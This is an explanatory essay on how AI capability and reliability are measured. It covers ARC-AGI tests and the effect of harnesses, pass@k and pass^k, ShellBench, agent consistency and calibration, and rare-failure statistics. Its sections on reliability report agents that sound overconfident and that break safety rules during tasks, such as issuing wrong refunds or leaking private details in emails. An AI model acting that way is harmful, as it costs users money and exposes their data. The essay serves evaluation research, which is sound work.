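Suppose some of a developer's training photographs of cows are mislabelled "no cow". A model that fits its training data perfectly has to give the wrong answer for each of these photographs, which it can do only by relying on irrelevant details, such as a fence post or a smudge on the lens. These details have little overall effect on its answers for new photographs from the same farm, but on a farm with fence posts everywhere, they can cause errors on photographs the model would otherwise have got right.

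Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. They arranged the training data so that the region of the world was a clue to the object, and in one version they also corrupted the labels with a probability of one half. Among models that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the new data. With clean labels, the relationship was positive, as usual. It was also positive, though weaker, among models trained on corrupted labels that stopped short of a perfect fit, so the misleading clue alone did not reverse the relationship. In an experiment with coloured digits, the relationship was likewise positive with few wrong labels and negative with many.

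They also prove a result for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. In plain words, the model must put noticeable weight on many irrelevant features, the new conditions must on average push those features against the weights, and the totals behind the correct answers must not be too large. Let $m$ be the number of irrelevant features the model uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $\gamma$ be the average push, $\sigma$ a measure of its randomness, and $C$ the largest total for any "yes" case. If $C$ is no more than $\tau\gamma m$, the chance that the new conditions overturn a correct "yes" is at least

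$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

For example, with $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, the chance is at least 34% if the model uses 30 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% if it uses 100.

More data may not help a model generalise. If one label in ten is wrong, a dataset ten times as large has ten times as many wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data.

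This may happen less often outside the laboratory, since a corruption rate of one half is extreme and many developers stop training before the fit is perfect. Sanyal and colleagues themselves cite two earlier studies that found the upward line in most but not all datasets. Their own result is mainly a warning to developers who scrape labels from the web and train until the model fits them perfectly.

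### Intelligence as efficient learning

A classifier tested on photographs from another camera is still doing the job its developers trained it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a known job is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or vast amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed fewer turns is more intelligent.

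Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper to apply the idea. Each puzzle in the set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, largely by brute-force search. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The ARC Prize foundation, which now runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results* table at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

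The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that practice accounts for part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Such practice would carry over to the hidden puzzles because they resembled the public ones. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity helped.

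### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make such preparation harder. It consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The prompt tells the model to win but does not explain the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The games assume only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

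Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation made the other 110 harder and deliberately different. It also checked the games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play was supposed to win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, apart from the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

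The score counts actions as well as victories. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes 100 actions on a level where a human takes 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. One that completes every level with twice as many actions as a human has a success rate of 100% but a score of 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. To save money, the official test stops a system at five times the human number of actions, so in practice a completed level scores at least 4%.

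Later levels carry more weight, because they require what the player should have learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. The number of levels completed also caps each game's score, so a system that finishes four out of five can earn at most 10/15, or 67%, however fast it plays.

The human figure was originally that of the second-best player on each level, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why both rules changed. In at least one level, an early choice made blindly could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so the second-best player's figure partly reflected luck. And a player who beat the baseline easily on all levels but one still ended up below 100%. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, which increased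 scores by about half a point. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and the announcement both give 115%.)

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people, though not necessarily most, completed each game at their first attempt. In the results for the public games, which are the easier ones, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level completed. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The median for a level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it, so a system that matches the baseline is playing like a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than playing like an average member of the public.

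### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next generation did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. In the 160 game records it examines, both models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out why it mattered. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

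Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. A success rate for first levels would not distinguish this win from one based on the real rule.

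Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.2% in late July, a new high. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, 62.7% and 99.9%, for a model that OpenAI released in September. The results differ because of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The standard-harness figures for the latest models come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

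| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's own table does not say which harness produced the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the gap from 81.2% leaves little doubt.

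GPT-6 Astra also learned with fewer actions than people did. In a run with the provider's harness that scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after they could win. The records show that the model managed with fewer actions by keeping compact notes, in a shorthand it invented, on the position of each object, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned.

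By Chollet's definition this is a large advance, if the model had not practised on similar games. Direct memorisation is unlikely because the test games are private. The foundation also excludes from its official ranking any systems it knows were prepared specially for the test. But a laboratory could have generated practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, as the foundation believes may have happened with the earlier puzzles. The rapid rise could reflect better general learning, targeted practice, or both.

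Measuring efficiency in actions also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record grows long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning set to "none" and 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting for this model.

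OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technology site The Decoder, the official harness had discarded that model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish results both with and without such settings.

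The standard figure is better for comparing models, and the provider's figure is closer to what a customer can get by switching on the same features. Mixing the two makes comparisons misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The choice of harness can even change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two in the providers' own.

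Neither of these harnesses contains advice about particular games. A harness that does can raise the score without making the model better at learning. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

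Engineering aimed at the whole test can raise scores much further. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware. The system ran the open-source model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics processor for nine hours. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It did not train on the test games, although one submission used a version of the model trained further on records of the system's earlier work. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together, with no single one decisive. Under Chollet's definition, part of the credit for such a score would go to Frieder, who knew what kind of test was coming.

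### Whether success at puzzles predicts success at work

Even learning every game unaided would show only that a model can learn a certain kind of game. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games are small and closed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. A refund agent, by contrast, has to deal with customers who change their minds, policies that contradict each other and cases where nobody is sure of the right answer. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

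A more basic objection is that tests of intelligence do not predict what users care about. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) plots models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not always have higher ratings. A second plot shows that models' results also differ across three more practical tests, including one on extracting names and other details from text. The evidence is thin because the argument rests on reading the plots, with no correlation coefficient in the main text, and because LMArena votes are an uncertain guide to practical value. The paper also predates ARC-AGI-3.

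Later events support part of the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when OpenAI's staff puzzled over its low score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took that score as a measure of general ability would have badly underestimated the model, although the harness probably caused much of the discrepancy.

Dhar and colleagues would replace intelligence with generality, or how well a model does across the whole range of tasks that people might give it. If $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$, and $Q$ specifies how often each task arises, then

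$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

This is a success rate over tasks instead of instances, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose $Q$. A model might be excellent on a programmer's mix of tasks but mediocre on a nurse's.

Because an average can conceal whether a model fails on the hardest tasks or on trivial ones, Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, which is higher the more tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. On its own, this measure can favour a weaker model. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 30 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The measure makes sense only beside another that shows how difficult the tasks were.

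Their case for testing on many tasks is sounder, although they overstate the gain. With $n$ tasks and $m$ questions in each, they give an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$, which treats every question as an independent sample of the model's general ability. This holds only if the model is equally good at every task. Otherwise, the differences between tasks leave an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, however many questions each task contains. The DROP reading test had the same problem, because its thousands of questions shared a few hundred passages. A tester who wants to know how well a model copes with new tasks should therefore add more tasks before adding questions to the old ones.

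An employer can avoid much of the difficulty of choosing $Q$ by drawing tasks from its own work. The research group Epoch AI did this with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities and score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in their providers' harnesses.

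## Average success and success every time

The shop's refund agent settled 80 of its 100 requests, but it attempted each only once. Two different agents could have produced that score. Agent A settles the same 80 requests every time and fails on the same 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of settling any request it receives. If the manager ran the test five times, both agents would average about 80%.

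Two other measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a request succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If there are $T$ requests, and each attempt at request $t$ succeeds independently with probability $p_t$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-p_t)^k\right), \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

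| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Which measure matters depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer who wants a short function can ask for five versions, test them all and keep one that works, so agent B would be nearly perfect. A refund agent's first decision moves money, and a customer whose claim it rejects may not ask again. Agent A's failures are also easier to manage. After a few repeated trials, the manager would know which kinds of request to pass to staff, whereas agent B could fail on any kind of request.

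A and B are the two extremes. For an average success rate $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$. If the average is 80%, pass^5 can be anything from 33% to 80%, and only repeated attempts can show where a real agent falls in that range. If the average is 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%.

### Three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents repeated attempts at 100 everyday tasks. Its makers modelled these on patterns they found among over 10 million personal-assistant requests. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. A language model checks the work on 90 of the tasks against a list of requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets every one. Code checks the other ten. The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops one of the five harnesses tested, created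 the benchmark with several partners.

The first results, in November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. A December revision extends them to 19 models and 84,600 attempts, with three attempts at each task for every combination of model, harness and reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average in both versions, at 62.5%. The highest pass rate for a single combination was 70%, by GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting in a harness called Pi.

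Across all models, 42.9% of attempts passed. At least one of the three attempts passed (pass@3) in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed (pass^3) in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 was 75.1% and its pass^3 was 48.8%. If it had been like agent B, with the same chance of passing every task, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%; if it had been like agent A, both would have been 62.5%. It was somewhat closer to A, but about a third of its failed attempts were on tasks it passed on another try under the same conditions.

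GPT-6 Astra's accuracy scores of 75% and 49% in one test both describe the same three attempts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, mistakenly reported that accuracy dropped from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated.

| Model | Attempts passed | All three attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
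| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% |

The models with higher success rates are generally also the ones that repeat their successes. Ranking them by pass^3 instead of success rate makes only two changes to the order, with GPT-6.2 Astra overtaking GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 overtaking Hy4. Both changes are small, and Koc and colleagues give no margin of error for them. It is harder to predict from a model's success rate how much lower its pass^3 will be. For each of the top five models, pass^3 is between 74% and 80% of the success rate, while for GPT-6 Luna it is less than half.

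Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the benchmark judged each attempt only once. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models tested. People who checked a sample of its verdicts confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Most tasks have at least seven requirements, so a single wrong verdict can fail good work and make a consistent agent look erratic.

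The pass mark is also strict. One task is to choose a restaurant that suits a whole group and name the files used to determine the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met all nine requirements in only 220. In 518 attempts, the only fault was not naming the files, and a user who only wanted a restaurant would have counted most of those as successes.

### Four parts of reliability

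An agent that repeats its successes under identical conditions may still fail when a customer words a request differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and divided it into four parts:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed
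- robustness: whether it copes with changes that should not matter
- predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail
- safety: how much harm its failures do

Their main measure of consistency starts from $\hat{p}_t$, the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds on task $t$. Each task scores $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is the average of these scores. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. With enough runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside the success rate. Using only a few runs also inflates the scores of inconsistent agents, because a few lucky or unlucky results in a row look like consistency. Over five runs, agent B would score about 0.49 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of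 success on each run would score 0.2. Two further measures compare the agent's actions and its costs from run to run.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the requests cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its robustness to rewording is 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of data, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

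To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence, and similarly at other levels. The calibration score sorts the $N$ answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ in each group of $n_b$ answers with the share $\bar{y}_b$ that were right:

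$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b|$$

Good calibration is not enough to show which answers need checking. If agent B reports 80% confidence on every request, its calibration is perfect, but the manager learns nothing about any particular refund. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a success received more confidence than a failure when the two are paired at random. The Brier score combines both qualities. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

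$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Agent B scores 0.84 by always reporting 80%. Agent A would score 1 if it reported 100% on the requests it settles and 0% on the rest, but if it reported 80% every time, it would also score 0.84. An agent can fail consistently on some requests without being able to flag them.

### What two years of models showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team kept the other 26. Agents attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero for models that supported this. The team also used GPT-4o to write five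 rewordings of each task.

The success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency remained low, even with the randomness setting at zero. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more. Part of the explanation could be that weaker models fail the same tasks every time, which raises their consistency score.

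Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but nearly all the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user of such a model might get an accurate estimate of how often it is wrong, but little help in telling which answers are wrong.

Rewording still caused trouble. Most leading models coped with it on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different search. Some rewordings also changed the difficulty of the question, which may account for some of the differences in accuracy. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent has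 much less reasoning to do. Other rewordings add typing errors and abbreviations.

Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with failed tools, but the test was mild. The software made 20% of calls fail, then retried each up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. According to the published code outline, an agent would have seen an error in only about 2% of its calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$).

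### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately, as

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest gets a safety score of 0.99, and including that in an average with its other scores would almost always raise the average. The team therefore treats safety as a condition that an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99, so it helps that the team also reports how often violations occur and how severe they are. The newest models broke fewer rules than older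 ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

ShellBench also has safety requirements, such as leaving private details out of an email. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts in the November results failed at least one of these requirements. The figure in the December revision is 17.1%. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 4,560 (11.2%) failed on safety. A benchmark that checked only the work would have counted those 4,560 as successes.

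GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had nearly the same success rate, passing 58.8% and 58.7% of their attempts. But among attempts with correct work, 4.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's failed a safety requirement, compared with 13.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

These percentages do not measure harm, because Koc and colleagues did not grade severity. In one task, 340 of 846 attempts failed a requirement not to recommend a duplicate payment or a wrong invoice total. In another, 646 of 846 failed because the agent's plan did not properly cover collecting a child from school, and an agent could fail just by leaving this out. The grader may also have been too strict, since people who checked 17 of the safety failures it reported confirmed only 10.

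### Whether more capable agents would be reliable anyway

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable too. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two agents with the same success rate below 100% can differ as much as A and B do.

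The objection has some force even for agents that sometimes fail. The consistency score cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$ for an agent with success rate $a$. That minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so an agent with a very high success rate cannot be very inconsistent. On ShellBench, the models with higher success rates also repeated more of their successes. But at GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 62.5%, pass^5 could be anywhere from about 10% to 62.5%. A high success rate also doesn't rule out the other problems. An agent that settles every request in its original wording might still fail when customers use their own words, or might disclose private data while settling the requests.

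A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for party ideas does not want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and would let users drop or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. They also think the standard should depend on who acts on the result. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work but unacceptable if nobody checks it.

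Their evidence for slow progress is limited. It comes from two benchmarks with one harness each. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task is worth almost four percentage points. GPT-4o judged the safety of the agents' behaviour, and its judgements may be unreliable. Setting the randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study also ends before GPT-6. ShellBench covers newer models, but it has no rewordings and no models from 2024, so it cannot show whether the trend has changed.

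Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions, and they recommend reporting how often all of several attempts succeed. In their view, a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and new evidence whenever developers change the model, its instructions or its tools. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition can yet apply to general-purpose agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent may meet and there is no agreement on what counts as a failure. The definition is easier to apply in the refund shop, which has one kind of task and a written policy. But the shop's manager would need many more than five runs to rely on an agent, because one that fails one time in twenty on a given request still has a 77%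 chance of getting it right five times in a row.

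## What test results can establish about rare failures

Five clean runs in a row are weak evidence, but longer clean runs support stronger claims, and a short calculation shows how strong.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with an unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

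$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. After 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%. Wilson's interval gives nearly 4% for the same result, mainly because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. To show that an agent fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

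Here, 95% confidence means only that if the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a test of 3,000 trials would show no failures at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent is good enough, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. The number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by the failure rate for 99%. Allowing for a single failure at 95% confidence raises the 3 to 4.7, so the tester should plan for about 4,700 trials.

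Testing a refund agent this way is affordable because, once staff have worked out the correct refund amounts for 3,000 past requests, an automated grader can check the agent's payments against them.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Other systems have to be far more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight for civil airliners. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

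Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Observing even one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000.

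Testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could complete the same exercise in about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so they don't get this speedup. A refund agent is closer to the system with one input a day, although each test takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

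Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, starting from what an observer believes about the failure rate and updating that belief as the clean hours accumulate. For an observer who starts with no opinion at all, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has the following chance of running for another $t$ hours:

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer may have good reason to start out more confident, perhaps because the same engineers have built reliable systems before, but then most of the final confidence comes from that starting belief. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before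 the test.

### Debugging and voting

Developers fix the faults they find, so a program's failure rate should fall during testing. But testing exposes the most frequent faults first, so later fixes tend to reduce the rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure more than tripled as developers fixed it. Over the same period, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 22 times the earlier estimate to 70 times the later one. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't would take another long run without failures.

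Testers could also try to establish a tiny failure rate by having three separately written programs vote on each answer and measuring how often each program is wrong. This method relies on the programs' mistakes being independent. If they are, and each program is wrong on one input in a million, two or more will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being hard for any program. Three language models voting on refunds could easily misread the same muddled message in the same way, so a manager would have to measure how often the vote itself is wrong.

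It is often easier to avoid needing such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required. The shop could similarly require staff to approve any refund above a fixed amount. This would limit the cost of each mistake, though it would not make the agent fail less often.

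### How far a driverless car has to drive

Driverless cars fall between the refund agent and the airliner. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much test driving would show that such cars were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

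A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, and then the tester has to estimate a rate. The margin of error on a count of $x$ rare events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the count, so an estimate within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are better than people by a modest amount takes longer still:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
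|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to their estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, could drive that far in 14 years. The objection is fair about the time, but the number of miles stays the same, and a company is unlikely to have 100,000 cars on the road until after the release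 the testing was supposed to justify.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has a record long enough to settle some of these questions. Waymo (2026) analysed about 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through June 2026. It counted 82% fewer crashes causing injury than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. There were 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, roughly 3 instead of 58.

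Chance cannot explain differences of this size, but the exact percentages depend on the human benchmark. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be roughly 75% instead of 82%.

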